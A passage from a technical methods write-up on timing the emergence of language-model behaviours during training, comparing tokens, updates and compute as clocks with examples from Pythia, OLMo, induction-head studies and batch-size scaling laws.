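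Chan and colleagues argue that the two smaller OLMo 2 models lack the capacity to learn to compare countries, given how rarely ordinary text teaches the task. They point to their experiments with small GPT-2 models, which failed to learn the correct method when too little of the training text taught it. Those experiments varied the data, not the model size, so they support the argument only by analogy. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the skill only at 999 billion tokens, so a study that stopped at 900 billion would have recorded that model as not having learned it either.

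The safest course is to report the correlation between the two orders for the behaviours that arise in both runs, and to list those that arise in only one. For a safety question, the list may matter more than the correlation.

### Ties, missed events and reversals

With 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints per model, an average of more than four tasks arise at each checkpoint. Tied tasks get the average of the ranks they occupy, and the researcher has to calculate the ordinary correlation of the ranks, because the short formula for Spearman's correlation is exact only without ties. Ties also favour the hypothesis about composites, because a composite that first appears at the same checkpoint as its components counts as in order.

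Models can appear to gain an ability at the same time because the checkpoints are too far apart to show a difference. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters on copying repeated random sequences. All five gain the ability by the same public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. The paper takes this as a sign that the shared batch size and text length determine the timing. But the previous public checkpoint is at 1.07 billion tokens, so one model could have learned to copy in about half as many tokens as another, and both would still first show the ability at the same checkpoint.

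Events before the first trained checkpoint also distort the correlation. If a behaviour is complete by that checkpoint in every model, it adds agreement without giving any information about order, much as an unreached task does at the end of training.

Behaviours can also disappear after they arise. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, a measure of the copying mechanism rose to 0.93 but had fallen to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. The first-crossing rule correctly dates when this ability arose but does not record that the model later partly lost it. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that models would keep an ability once they gained it, and confirmed this for their own tasks. Billa's requirement of three consecutive checkpoints excludes brief lucky scores, but three checkpoints can span a few hundred updates or many thousand, depending on their spacing.

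### Accuracy and continuous scores

Exact-match accuracy makes long answers look late. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give a simple model of this. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability

accuracy ≈ p^L.

A model reaches 50% accuracy when p, its probability of getting each token right, is 0.5 for a one-token answer, 0.87 for five tokens and 0.93 for ten. If two abilities improved at the same rate per token, the one with longer answers would still emerge later. Each answer has the same number of tokens for every model that shares a tokeniser, so this effect also makes the models' emergence orders more similar. A high correlation between those orders may therefore partly reflect answer length.

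Schaeffer and colleagues studied jumps between models of different sizes. The GPT-3 family's accuracy on arithmetic seemed to jump at a certain size when the answers had four or five digits, but a score that counted wrong tokens improved smoothly. They also tested the models on more questions and found that even the smaller ones did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that earlier work had labelled emergent appeared under just two scores, both of which give no credit for nearly right answers: exact match and picking the right option in a multiple-choice question.

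The number of questions also limits precision. One of Liu and colleagues' tests has five questions, so a single answer changes the score by 20 percentage points and can shift the emergence time by one or more checkpoints.

A continuous score, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, shows progress that accuracy hides, but it still needs a threshold. Billa tried the midpoint between each run's starting and final log-probability, and the models passed it 3 to 15 times earlier than 50% accuracy. At that point their accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%, so they could not yet do the tasks. The midpoint also depends on where each run ends, so it has the weakness that Liu and colleagues found in relative thresholds.

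Some jumps still appear when performance is measured with a continuous score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) scores addition problems by the worst-predicted token in each answer, a continuous measure, and the trained models still fall into two separate groups. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) finds that performance on two large exam-style benchmarks starts to improve at a tipping point under both accuracy and continuous scores.

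When dating a behaviour, how steeply it rises matters more than whether the jump is "real". If a model goes from 5% to 95% between two neighbouring checkpoints, every threshold in between gives the same date. If it climbs slowly over half the run, the date depends almost entirely on the threshold. The interval between the dates at 30% and 70% shows how steep the rise is, and is a reasonable error bar.

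### How much runs of the same size differ

Behaviours can arise in a different order in two runs of the same model, so we shouldn't expect the orders at different sizes to correlate perfectly. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new Pythia runs so that researchers could measure this variation between runs. With the original runs, there are ten at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differ only in their random seeds, which determine the initial weights and how the data is divided into batches.

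The runs mostly agreed. Test scores started to change after about 1,000 updates at every size, and most measures were close to their final level by 10,000. The runs agreed less on individual answers to multiple-choice questions, where two runs of the same size matched only moderately at the end of training (Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The researchers also used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method, to sort the checkpoints into five states according to properties of the weights. In the 160-million-parameter runs, the first change of state always came at update 2,000. In the 410-million-parameter runs, it came at update 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600, even after the researchers excluded two runs that had spikes in their loss and sudden drops in performance. Someone with a single 410-million-parameter run would have had a two-in-ten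 chance of getting one of those two. The states describe weights, not behaviours, and the researchers fitted them separately for each size, so the second state in one size need not correspond to the second in another.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that between updates 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender agreement and, at the same time, shifted suddenly towards words for men. The social bias scores varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to unreliable tests. Dates for alignment-relevant behaviours may therefore need wider error bars than dates for skills such as copying or arithmetic.

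Chance can reverse the order in which two tasks emerge. In Billa's main run of the 405,000-parameter model, the hardest addition task emerged at update 7,500 and the hardest remainder task at 16,000. In the baseline run of a separate experiment with the same model, the remainder task again emerged at 16,000, but the addition task emerged at 19,500. The order of all eight tasks at that level was still similar in the two runs, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

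That figure suggests that correlations between sizes are better judged by how far they fall below correlations between runs of the same size, which a researcher can calculate with several runs per size. Liu and colleagues had only one run of each model, so no one can tell how much of the gap between their mean correlation of 0.81 and a perfect 1 is due to chance.

Earlier training, as well as the seed, can cause variation at a fixed size. Cheng and colleagues' four models all trained on the same text, but one had first trained on logical derivations. It reached 80% average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than the model that started from random weights. To separate the effects of data order and initial weights, a researcher can use the Pythia runs at 160 million parameters that vary only one of them. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic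 Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, included three runs of each kind among 18 Pythia runs. They found that literary text did more to move models towards their final weights early in training, while scientific and technical text did more later. This pattern was broadly the same in all the runs.

### Orders of internal measurements

Billa also compared Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using a measure of their internal activity called RankMe. It estimates how many independent directions the activity uses when the model reads a set of prompts:

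RankMe = exp(−Σ s_i ln s_i),

where the s_i are the singular values of the activity (the strengths of its separate directions), scaled to add up to 1. If all the activity lies equally in two directions, RankMe is 2.

Billa ranked seven sets of prompts, on tasks such as grammar, analogies and arithmetic, by their RankMe values. The ranking was identical in the two smaller models (ρ = 1.0). In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, arithmetic and learning from examples in the prompt swapped places (ρ = 0.964). The correlation between the smallest and largest models was above 0.92 at 71 of their 72 shared checkpoints.

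These high correlations compare how large RankMe is for each set of prompts at the same update, so they are not evidence about the order in which behaviours emerge. The timing of RankMe's lowest value offers little to compare, since it fell between updates 32 and 256 for all seven sets in all three models.

Billa claims that this early fall in RankMe comes before a model learns any task that is hard for it. Pythia 2.8B, for example, answered no logical deduction puzzles correctly up to update 10,000, 24% at update 50,000 and 50% at the end of training. RankMe for these puzzles had fallen to its minimum by update 32, but it had also done so in the 410-million-parameter model, which never got more than 28% right and then dropped to 4%. A fall this early will precede almost anything a model learns, and here it didn't distinguish the model that learned the task from the one that failed. Billa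 also found that RankMe doesn't predict the order in which a model learns the hard tasks.

### Testing for a common rate

Identical orders still leave open whether one model simply goes through the same sequence faster. To test this, write t_ij for the time at which model j reaches event i, and fit

log t_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + e_ij.

The event effect a_i is large for events that come late in every model. The model effect b_j is large for models that reach every event late, and e_ij is what remains. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the equation means that one model takes a constant multiple of another's time for every event. With two models, this is the ratio test from the previous step.

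As in that test, if the batch size is constant, the times can be measured in updates, tokens, compute or share of the run. Switching between these clocks changes only μ and b_j, so the remainders stay the same.

If an event shifts with scale, it leaves a remainder too large to be chance. Statisticians call this an interaction between event and model. In the table of five puzzles, dividing the smaller model's times by the larger model's gives 1.22 for sorting, 1.46 for addition, 1.30 for remainders, 1.47 for multiplication and 0.24 for parity. The larger model learned the first four tasks in roughly three-quarters of the smaller one's time, but took four times as long to learn parity.

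An ordinary least-squares fit nearly hides this. The average of the five log ratios corresponds to a ratio of 0.96, which would suggest that the two models learn at about the same rate. Without parity, the ratio is 1.36. The researcher therefore has to look at the individual residuals or use the median ratio (here 1.30), which one unusual event can't move far.

Two models are also not enough to show that an event shifts steadily with scale. Across Billa's six model sizes, from smallest to largest, the parity task took 900, 900, 3,700, 2,500, 600 and 900 updates, with no trend. The hardest remainder task is a better candidate, since its time fell with each increase in size, from 16,000 updates to 5,800. The time for the hardest addition task went up and down between 6,900 and 13,000. But addition took 19,500 updates in the other run of the smallest model, so much of the variation between sizes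 could be chance. Billa also used a lower learning rate for the three larger models, so size was not the only difference.

Researchers need several runs per size to distinguish an interaction between event and size from a chance delay. They can then average the log times for each event and size, fit the equation to the averages, and check whether the residuals are larger than the differences between seeds would produce. If a run ends before an event occurs, the event can stay in the analysis, because survival models of the same form can use the fact that it had not occurred by then.

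Biologists use a similar equation to match stages of brain development between mammals. In *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, the logarithm of the day after conception equals an intercept for the species, plus a slope for the species multiplied by the event's position on a common scale, plus interaction terms. The scale covers 271 events, and *Translating time*, a review of the method, reports that the dataset has since grown to 573 time points. The interaction terms mark events that come unusually early or late in some species, such as the formation of neurons in the cortex, which comes relatively later in primates than in rodents. Unlike the simpler equation, this one gives each species its own slope, so a species can fall proportionally further behind as development goes on. If training runs of different sizes had different slopes, the ratio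 between their times would change steadily from early events to late ones.

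## Tokens seen and number of updates

Counting tokens and counting updates give the same comparison within a family that uses one batch size, such as Pythia. If the larger run also uses larger batches, as the largest K2-Horizon run did, it makes fewer updates for the same number of tokens, so the two counts give different comparisons.

The argument for tokens is strongest within a single model family. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, reports that all of them saw the same data in the same order, and that researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text that came before it. At 10 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model and the 12-billion-parameter model have therefore trained on identical text. If only one of them shows a behaviour, the reason can't be that it saw the relevant text sooner. Matching the models by compute loses this advantage, because the 12-billion-parameter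 model would then have seen only about 1/170 as much text as the smaller one.

### Induction heads

Much of the evidence for using tokens seen as the clock concerns induction heads. These are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. An attention head is a component that, at each token, draws information from selected earlier tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how induction heads work in small models. The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers, so a standard one-layer model can't implement it. The first head copies information about each token into the next position. The second uses that information to find a position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

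The researchers tracked the effect using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After induction heads formed, the model was better at completing "Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Potter", because it now predicted another "Dursley".

To detect induction heads, researchers show the model a string of random tokens twice. Knowledge of language doesn't help with random tokens, so the model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. The prefix-matching score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token it should copy.

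Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, as a sign of how well it used earlier text. In every model with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss, and induction heads formed at the same time. Models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order, and none saw any example twice.

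This was early but coarse evidence for a common token count. The researchers had about 15 snapshots of each of the larger models, mostly taken each time the number of updates doubled. For models up to 810 million parameters, one snapshot came at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion, so an almost twofold difference in timing could have gone unnoticed. The interval was longer for the two largest models because their batches grew at that point. A separate set of small models had snapshots every 50 updates, and in those the change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens.

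The same study shows that models trained on the same text can develop an ability at different times. The researchers altered the attention heads so that they could use the previous token directly. One-layer models then developed the copying ability, and two-layer models developed it earlier than unaltered two-layer models. Tokens are therefore a safer clock for comparing models that differ only in size than for comparing models that also differ in design.

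### Four tasks in Pythia

Tigges and colleagues had many more checkpoints to work with. They tested Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on four tasks:

- finishing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary";
- finishing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32;
- choosing the pronoun that usually goes with a person's name;
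- choosing "are" over "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

Beyond a fairly small size, larger models did not learn faster. On the pronoun task, all models above 70 million parameters learned at about the same rate, and on the year task all models above 160 million did. On the task with John and Mary, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while the models with 6.9 and 12 billion learned no faster than the one with 160 million.

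To see why, the researchers traced the components responsible for two of the tasks, in models up to 2.8 billion parameters. In most models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and right afterward the models could complete the years. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence about John and Mary, emerged at 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned that task. The researchers suggest that a limit on how fast these components can form also limits how fast large models learn the tasks.

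The researchers relate this to a hypothesis that models learn skills in order of how often the training text calls for them. All Pythia models see the same text, so they would need each skill equally often and learn it after about the same number of tokens. If that held for every skill, tokens would be the right clock. But the researchers chose tasks that small models can learn, and they warn that harder tasks may behave differently. Comparing countries did behave differently, as the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned it after less than half as many tokens as the 13-billion-parameter one. "Similar" is also a loose description of 2 to 8 billion tokens, a fourfold range.

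Even so, these results count heavily against compute as a clock for early events. By the 6ND rule, 2 billion tokens cost

6 × (7 × 10^7) × (2 × 10^9) = 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP

for the 70-million-parameter model, and

6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^9) = 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP

for the 12-billion-parameter model, about 170 times as much. If compute were the right clock, the larger model would reach an event that the smaller one reaches at 2 billion tokens after only 12 million, which is before its sixth update. At that point it has barely begun to learn which words are common.

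The results support updates just as well as tokens, and only comparisons with other families can separate the two.

### The same phases at different times

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made such a comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A 1-gram model predicts each word from its overall frequency alone. A 2-gram model uses the previous word, and a 5-gram model uses the previous four. The researchers asked which of these n-gram models a language model most resembled at each stage of training.

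The study used 1,418 checkpoints from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of an open version of GPT-2, and 18 models trained for the study. Those 18 covered three architectures: a transformer, a state-space model called Mamba, and a modern recurrent network called RWKV. The study tested the checkpoints on a set of words in natural sentences that appeared in none of the training data.

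In all the models, predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams, and the resemblance to shorter n-grams weakened as they moved on to longer ones. In a second analysis, the researchers predicted each model's word probabilities from word frequency, 5-gram probability and similarity in meaning between the word and its context. At their best, these three factors accounted for 86 to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. In the larger Pythia models, they explained less than half of it up to about update 32, which makes the sixth update an implausible date for induction heads.

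The models went through the phases in the same order across sizes, datasets and architectures, but at different times. Within Pythia, larger models generally entered the phases earlier, but in the GPT-2 pair the larger model entered them later. The models trained on OpenWebText, a smaller collection of web pages, processed about 0.5 million tokens per update, compared with 2 million for Pythia. But they generally entered the phases after fewer updates, and so after less than a quarter as many tokens. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that tokens explain the timing no better than updates do.

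The comparison shows that a token count from one family can be wrong by a factor of four or more when applied to another, even for models of similar size. The cause of the difference is unclear because the two groups differ in training text and sequence length as well as batch size.

### A law for induction heads

Tatsuya Aoyama, Ethan Wilcox and Nathan Schneider ran a more controlled test in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varying the batch size while keeping the text the same. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters, using batches of 4 to 512 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. They also included six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, bringing the analysis to 35 models. They dated induction heads to the point where the prefix-matching score began to rise.

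The batch size B (in sequences) and the context length C (tokens per sequence) predicted that date well.

updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Each update uses B × C tokens, so multiplying by that gives

tokens = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Both exponents would be zero in the first formula if updates were a perfect clock for this event, and in the second if tokens were. All four are well away from zero. Updates are the steadier clock when batch size changes (0.37, against 0.63 for tokens), and tokens are steadier when context length changes (0.38, against 0.62 for updates).

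Model size had no significant effect on the number of updates (p = 0.97). The estimated effect was close to zero, but the 95% interval includes changes of about a third in either direction for a tenfold increase in size. Evidence on large models is also limited, because every model above 350 million parameters was a Pythia model with the same batch size and context length.

Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update. Since e^13.26 is about 574,000, the formula gives

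574,000 × 1,024^0.63 × 2,048^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1 ≈ 0.82 billion tokens,

or about 390 updates. Now take a hypothetical large run with 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens:

574,000 × 15,360^0.63 × 4,096^0.38 ≈ 574,000 × 434 × 23.6 ≈ 5.9 billion tokens,

or about 93 updates. The large run forms induction heads seven times later than Pythia in tokens and four times earlier in updates. The formula contains no term for model size, so the whole difference comes from how the developer divided the text into batches.

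The second calculation extrapolates far beyond the data, from batches of at most 2.1 million tokens to one of 63 million. That size isn't absurd, since the largest K2-Horizon model used batches of about 34 million tokens. But other fits in the paper give noticeably different answers for the hypothetical run.

| What the fit uses | Pythia's settings | Hypothetical large run |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score, 35 models | 390 updates, 0.8 billion tokens | 93 updates, 5.9 billion tokens |
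| Prefix-matching score, six settings with three seeds each | 330 updates, 0.7 billion tokens | 61 updates, 3.8 billion tokens |
| Accuracy at copying, 35 models | 450 updates, 0.9 billion tokens | 52 updates, 3.3 billion tokens |

In all three fits, the event comes later in tokens and earlier in updates. The third row also shows that at least one of the formulas must fail somewhere between Pythia's settings and those of the large run. Aoyama and colleagues found that copying accuracy always began to rise after the heads began to form. The formulas reproduce this order with Pythia's settings, giving 450 updates for accuracy and 390 for the heads, but reverse it in the large run, giving 52 for accuracy and 93 for the heads.

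There is also direct evidence that the benefit of larger batches runs out. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, induction heads took about 3,200 updates to form with a batch of 16 sequences, 970 with 128 and 810 with 512. Going from 128 to 512 sequences reduced the number of updates by only a sixth, whereas the law predicts two-fifths. If batches larger than Pythia's did not reduce the number of updates any further, the hypothetical run would need about 390 updates and 25 billion tokens. The figure of 5.9 billion tokens may therefore be much too low.

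The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide another check on the law. They trained on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 128 sequences per batch. The law predicts the change at 0.37 billion tokens for these settings, but it came at 1 to 3 billion. Their sequences were four times longer than any in the fit, and Aoyama and colleagues suggest that very long contexts may delay induction heads by making the earlier occurrence of a token harder to find. The learning rate was also still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, which may have delayed the change.

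### Critical batch size

Larger batches stop helping once they no longer make each update much more accurate. Each update relies on an estimate of the best direction to move the weights. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and averaging over more text reduces the noise. While noise dominates, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed, so the number of tokens stays about the same. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch again reduces the number of updates very little, so the number of tokens roughly doubles.

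McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let S be the number of updates a run needs to reach some level of performance, and E the number of training examples. Each has a minimum, S_min with very large batches and E_min with very small ones. Then

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since E = B × S, the formula can be rearranged into

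S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B) and E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit).

At a tenth of the critical batch size, a run needs only 10% more tokens than the minimum but 11 times the minimum number of updates. At the critical batch size, it needs twice the minimum of both. At ten times the critical batch size, it needs 11 times the minimum number of tokens but only 10% more updates than the minimum. Tokens are therefore a good clock for comparing runs well below the critical batch size, and updates are a good clock for runs well above it.

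*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) later measured the critical batch size in language models, defining it as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more updates than it would if larger batches stayed fully efficient. In models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the critical size grew with the amount of training data but hardly at all with model size. This supports using tokens as a clock, because two models of different sizes trained with the same batch size and amount of data should be about equally far from their critical sizes.

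Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the critical batch size changes during training. They took various checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and trained several copies of each for another 2 billion tokens, using a different batch size for each copy. They defined the critical size as the largest batch that didn't noticeably worsen the loss. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in both models.

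The token clock is therefore least reliable early in training, when induction heads form. Batch size can matter much less by the end of a run. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes runs of 10.4 billion tokens with batches from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. With the best learning rate for each batch size, the lowest losses differed by at most 0.004. According to the induction-head law, with eight times as many sequences per batch, the heads form after 3.7 times as many tokens. Both results can be true if the larger batch is inefficient only briefly at the start and the run later catches up.

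The learning rate may also explain part of the delay. Merrill and colleagues raised it along with the batch size, as the theory requires, and in the hypersphere experiments the best learning rate rose roughly with the square root of the batch size. Aoyama and colleagues used the same learning rate for all their models. Their large-batch models may therefore have improved less with each update than they could have, which would exaggerate the delay in tokens.

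Merrill and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that doubled twice during the run, and it reached a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer updates. When the batch size changes during a run, updates and tokens are no longer proportional, so the ratio tests in the earlier steps give different results for the two clocks.

### Using the two clocks as limits

The 2018 formulas suggest a way to use both clocks when the larger run has larger batches. As the batch size B increases, the number of tokens needed, E, can only rise, and the number of updates needed, S, can only fall. So if the runs differ only in batch size, the event should come no earlier in the larger run when measured in tokens, and no later when measured in updates.

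In the K2-Horizon example, the limits for the 375-billion-parameter model are the earlier estimates of 500 billion tokens (equal tokens) and 2 trillion (equal updates). The small model's batch, about 8 million tokens, is below the critical batch size of 17 million that Merrill and colleagues measured in OLMo, and the large model's, about 34 million, is above it. The event should therefore come somewhat after 500 billion tokens but well before 2 trillion. For an event in the first few billion tokens, when the critical batch size is much smaller, the equal-updates estimate would be the better guess.

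These limits depend on the formula, which has critics. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out that it makes the smallest possible batch the most efficient use of data. In practice, with the standard optimiser AdamW, very small batches waste data as well. Schaipp instead gives the batch size and the number of updates separate terms in the loss law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/K^γ.

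Here M is the batch size in tokens, K is the number of updates, and E, A, B and C are fitted constants. For a fixed amount of data D = M × K, a larger batch shrinks the third term and enlarges the fourth, so an intermediate batch size is best. If a small run used a batch below its best size, a run with larger batches could reach the event after fewer tokens, and the lower limit would no longer hold. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise argues that the original theory no longer fits current learning-rate schedules, and replaces it with a new relation between data and updates.

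In Schaipp's fit, the best batch size for a run of D tokens is 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens, regardless of model size. For Pythia's 300 billion tokens, that is 2.1 million, which happens to be the batch size Pythia used. For the 30 trillion tokens of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 run, it would be about 28 million, if the rule holds that far. Developers who follow such a rule will use larger batches as their datasets grow. Early events such as the formation of induction heads would then come at higher token counts in frontier runs than in small open ones, even if model size made no difference.

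### Equal tokens and equal text

The token clock counts repeated tokens, so models at the same token count may have seen different amounts of unique text. The OPT models saw each of their unique tokens 1.7 times on average. A model trained on the same number of tokens without repeats would finish at the same count but would have seen much more varied text. It could acquire behaviours that depend on variety at a lower token count than OPT, but OPT could be first to acquire behaviours that depend on seeing the same passages repeatedly.

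This can affect comparisons within a model family too. Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on the original dataset and the other on a copy without duplicate documents. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) notes that the 14- and 31-million-parameter models used the original, so they were trained on different text from the deduplicated versions of the larger models. The paper found that the distribution of the models' weights developed similarly on both datasets, which is reassuring but doesn't show when particular behaviours arise.

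Repeated text can affect two models differently even when both see the same data in the same order. If a larger model remembers more of a passage from the first reading, it learns less from the second, although the token clock advances equally for both models. This problem largely doesn't affect events in the first few billion tokens, because a run normally finishes its first pass through the data much later, but duplicate documents within the dataset can still cause it.

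Text from different sources also gives models different amounts of practice at copying. Aoyama and colleagues found that, within stretches of 1,024 tokens, a repeated token was followed by the same token as before 54% of the time in the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, and 14% of the time in CC-100, a collection of web pages. When they reduced the share of sequences with repeated token pairs, keeping batch size and context length fixed, the copying behaviour grew more slowly and ended up weaker, but it didn't start at a significantly different time. In artificial text with very few repeated pairs, induction heads never formed.

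Alignment-relevant behaviours may depend on rare kinds of text, such as stories about deception or examples of people refusing dangerous requests. Two runs can have equal token counts but very different amounts of this text, especially if one developer filters it out or changes the data mixture late in training. Where the training data is public, researchers can count the relevant passages seen before each checkpoint and compare the models on that count too.

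## Compute spent and share of the planned run

Training compute depends on model size, unlike the number of tokens or updates. Developers also budget in compute, since their available chips and time set a total that they then divide between a larger model and more text. Outsiders such as Epoch AI roughly estimate the compute used to train closed models from the number of chips and the length of the run, even when the parameter and token counts are secret.

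### Emergent abilities on a compute axis

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted test scores against training compute and looked for curves that stay at chance up to some amount of compute and then rise well above chance. On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, the rise came at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in the GPT-3 family and about 10^23 FLOP in Google's LaMDA family.

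They didn't plot scores against data size because many families use the same number of training examples for every model, so all the models in such a family would fall at the same point on a token axis. Using the same amount of data also makes compute roughly proportional to parameters. The curves therefore look much alike whether scores are plotted against compute or parameters, and a comparison within one family can't show which of the two matters.

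Comparing model families helps a little. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar compute, and both score well above chance on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. But models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less scored at about chance, so the compute threshold for doing better could lie anywhere in a fifty-fold range. Wei and colleagues warn that no single quantity captures scale, and that better training data may lower the compute an ability needs.

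Each point in these plots represents a finished model, so the plots don't show when an ability arises during training. For example, the largest GPT-3 model had spent 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP after 22 billion tokens, 7% of the way through training, but we can't tell from the plots whether it could add three-digit numbers by then.

An ability that is missing at every amount of compute tested may still appear with more compute. GPT-3 and Chinchilla both failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. PaLM, which has a similar architecture, later passed the test after training with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Chinchilla.

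### What equal compute compares

Training the 70-million-parameter Pythia model took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. The 12-billion-parameter model used that much on its first 1.75 billion tokens, or 0.6% of its run. Most Pythia models form induction heads slightly after that point, so a comparison at equal compute is between a fully trained small model and a large one that has probably not yet learned to copy.

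The loss law shows what each model is short of. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give one set of fitted constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these, three Pythia models compare as follows at 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP:

| Model | Tokens seen | Share of the run | Extra loss from few parameters | Extra loss from little text | Predicted loss |
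|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 300 billion | 100% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 2.85 |
| 1 billion | 21 billion | 7% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.52 |
| 12 billion | 1.75 billion | 0.6% | 0.15 | 0.87 | 2.83 |

The smallest and largest models have almost the same predicted loss because the smallest is limited by its capacity and the largest by how little text it has been trained on. A behaviour that depends on rare passages could therefore appear only in the smallest model, while one that needs more capacity might never appear there. The figures are rough, because the constants come from other models and other text, and 0.15 tokens per parameter is far from normal practice.

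Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, measured the same effect in models with 11 to 411 million parameters. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the part of the loss that training can remove fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes as compute grew. Each ratio had its own line, parallel to the others, so compute alone didn't determine the loss.

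### What to count as compute

Researchers disagree about which parameters to count in the N of the 6ND rule. Many models have an input table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and an output table, which turns the model's final activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These token tables take up much of a small model and very little of a large one. In the smallest model that *Pythia* describes, 18.9 million of the 70 million parameters lie outside the tables, compared with 11.3 billion in the 12-billion-parameter model.

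The field was once misled about how to use compute because embedding tables were left out of the count. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues left them out and found that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues included them and found C^0.50. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger under the 2020 rule and 3.2 times larger under the 2022 rule.

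Pearce and Song traced most of the difference to whether the embedding tables are counted. When they took Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law, left the tables out of the count, and restricted it to models as small as Kaplan's, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with the tables counted and 0.74 without them. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) points to two further causes: Kaplan's compute count left out the output table's arithmetic, and the learning-rate warmup was too long for small models.

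Pearce and Song recommend counting all parameters, while *Pythia* recommends leaving out the input and output tables for most analyses. For a compute clock, it is probably best to count the output table but not the input table. Looking up a row in the input table takes almost no compute, but the model multiplies by the whole output table at every token. In the Pythia example, the 12-billion-parameter model has used as much compute as the finished 70-million-parameter one after 1.75 billion tokens if both tables count, a little over 1.1 billion if only the output table does, and 0.5 billion if neither does.

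For mixture-of-experts models, N should be the number of active parameters, and counting all parameters can reverse a comparison. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) covers two Japanese models, each trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. One is dense, with 8.59 billion parameters. The other is a mixture-of-experts model with 32.14 billion, of which 3.83 billion are active per token. Based on active parameters, the mixture-of-experts model used 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half of the dense model's 5.4 × 10^23. Based on all parameters, it would appear to have used 2.0 × 10^24, nearly four times as much as the dense model. If both models acquired a behaviour after a trillion tokens, the mixture-of-experts model would have needed less compute to acquire it by the first count and more by the second.

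### Forecasting memorisation on a fixed budget

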